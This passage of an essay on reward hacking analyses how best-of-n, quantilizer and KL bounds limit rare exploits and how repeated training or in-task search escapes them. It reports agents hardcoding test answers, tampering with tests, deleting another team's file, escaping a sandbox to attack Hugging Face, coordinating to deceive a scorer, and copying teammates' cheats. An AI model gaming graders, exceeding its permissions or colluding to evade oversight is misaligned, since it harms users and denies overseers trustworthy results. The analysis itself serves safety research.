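Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a different guarantee, which does not require knowing how good the proxy is. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted starting model by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities, instead of choosing the single best output. No output therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the starting model.

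Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar property. A developer draws $n$ outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can win only if it is among the $n$, which has a probability of at most $n$ times its original probability. Therefore, for any measure of harm $h$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[h(y)]\le n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h(y)].$$

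With $n=100$, exploit A can rise from 1 in 1,000 outputs to at most 1 in 10, and exploit B from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. Exploit C cannot exceed 1 in 62,500. If the starting model solves a task honestly 10% of the time, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include an honest solution. If the starting model causes a serious accident once in a billion attempts, best-of-100 will cause one at most once in 10 million, even if the grader gives accidents the highest possible score.

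The bound is less reassuring the more often the starting model does harm. If that model does harm in 1% of attempts, best-of-100 could do harm in as many as 63%.

This is a much stronger limit than a KL budget. Best-of-100 moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats, but another policy with the same divergence could use exploit C in about 27% of its outputs.

Repeated updates escape the bound because it applies relative to the policy that produced the samples, and training keeps changing that policy. Suppose the developer trains a model to imitate the winners of best-of-100 and then applies best-of-100 to the new model. If the imitation is perfect, two rounds have the same effect as best-of-10,000, and three rounds the same as best-of-1,000,000. In general, after $k$ rounds an exploit with initial probability $p$ has probability

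$$1-(1-p)^{100^k}$$

on a task where nothing else earns reward.

| Exploit | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 in 1,000) | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B (1 in 100,000) | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| C (1 in 6.25 million) | 0.0016% | 0.16% | 15% | over 99.9% |

A real run would follow the last row only if it sampled exploit C in the first round, which takes 6.25 million outputs on average. With fewer outputs, the imitation data would probably contain no examples of the exploit, so it would stay rare. The guarantee no longer rules out learning the exploit, but limited sampling may still prevent it.

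Policy-gradient updates are smaller than a round of best-of-100, but a run has many more of them. Even if each update could raise exploit C's probability by at most 20%, 86 increases of that size would make it nearly certain.

A KL penalty against a fixed reference restores a limit of this kind for the penalized optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, that optimum makes no output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The factor is 100 when $\beta$ is about 0.22. At $\beta=0.02$, the largest value in UK AISI's main comparison, it is about $5\times10^{21}$, which is too large to offer any protection here.

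### When common exploits do the damage

The bounds above are most useful if the harmful behavior is rare in the starting model, but a simple exploit that appears often can do plenty of harm. It can also bring a policy to the maximum of a bounded reward. If exploit A passes every task, a coding agent that always uses it can't earn more reward by switching to exploit C, but its users still receive programs that don't work.

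Ray's experiments include an extreme version of this. A simple policy-gradient learner chose among a fixed set of answer templates for tool calls. With the buggy grader, it reached the maximum reward of 1.000, but only 17.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 91.6% with the strict grader. The set therefore contained correct answers, but the buggy grader rewarded some incorrect answers just as highly. The experiment used deliberate bugs and no neural network, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

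In a more practical example from Gray Swan's scenarios, Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. Deleting the wrong file takes far less exploration than tampering with a test environment in four unlikely steps.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which an AI classifier rated about a fifth as causing significant or severe harm. The collection includes 622 reports of destructive actions and only 45 of tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about serious failures. The classifier labeled just 6% as reward hacking, so much of the harm may have come from ordinary mistakes unrelated to a flawed reward.

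Falling short of the proxy optimum can also cause harm directly. In Island Navigation, the smaller models walked into the water because they had not found the safe route, which would have earned more reward.

Distance from the optimum still offers some protection. An agent that has never learned to disable its monitoring is safer than one that has, even if both hardcode test answers. But distance protects only against behaviors that remain rare, and a common behavior can become more harmful without becoming more frequent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more damage at the same cheating rate, partly because they may find methods that are harder to detect.

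### Exploits found after training

A model may also do far more tasks after training than during it. The coding agent will probably never sample exploit C in training. But if users then give it a million similar tasks a day, and its propensity to use the exploit stays the same, there is a 67% chance that exploit C appears within a week. The exploit would still be rare, but a single use might matter if it does serious harm.

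The propensity may change, because an agent can search while it works. Within one task, it can read an error message, try another approach and inspect the files it finds. A model that reasons about its grader could find an exploit this way even if no training rollout contained it.

Such a search can extend beyond the test environment. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Faisal's account does not establish whether they had learned similar behavior in training. Either way, so many agents exchanging messages had many more chances to find an exploit than one agent would have in a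 single attempt.

Once one agent finds an exploit, others may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

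The effect also carried over to a different problem with no shared work to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The high rate in the first round suggests that these cheats were fairly easy to find, so the experiments do not show that agents would discover something like exploit C. But they do suggest that a rare discovery could become common within a group without further training.

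An exploit found this way does not change the model's parameters, and a new conversation may begin with no trace of it. But if developers train the next model on the agents' successful work, a filter that keeps whatever passes the tests would also keep the exploit, as happened in Khalifa and colleagues' data. The next training run would then start with examples of an exploit that the previous run had been very unlikely to sample.
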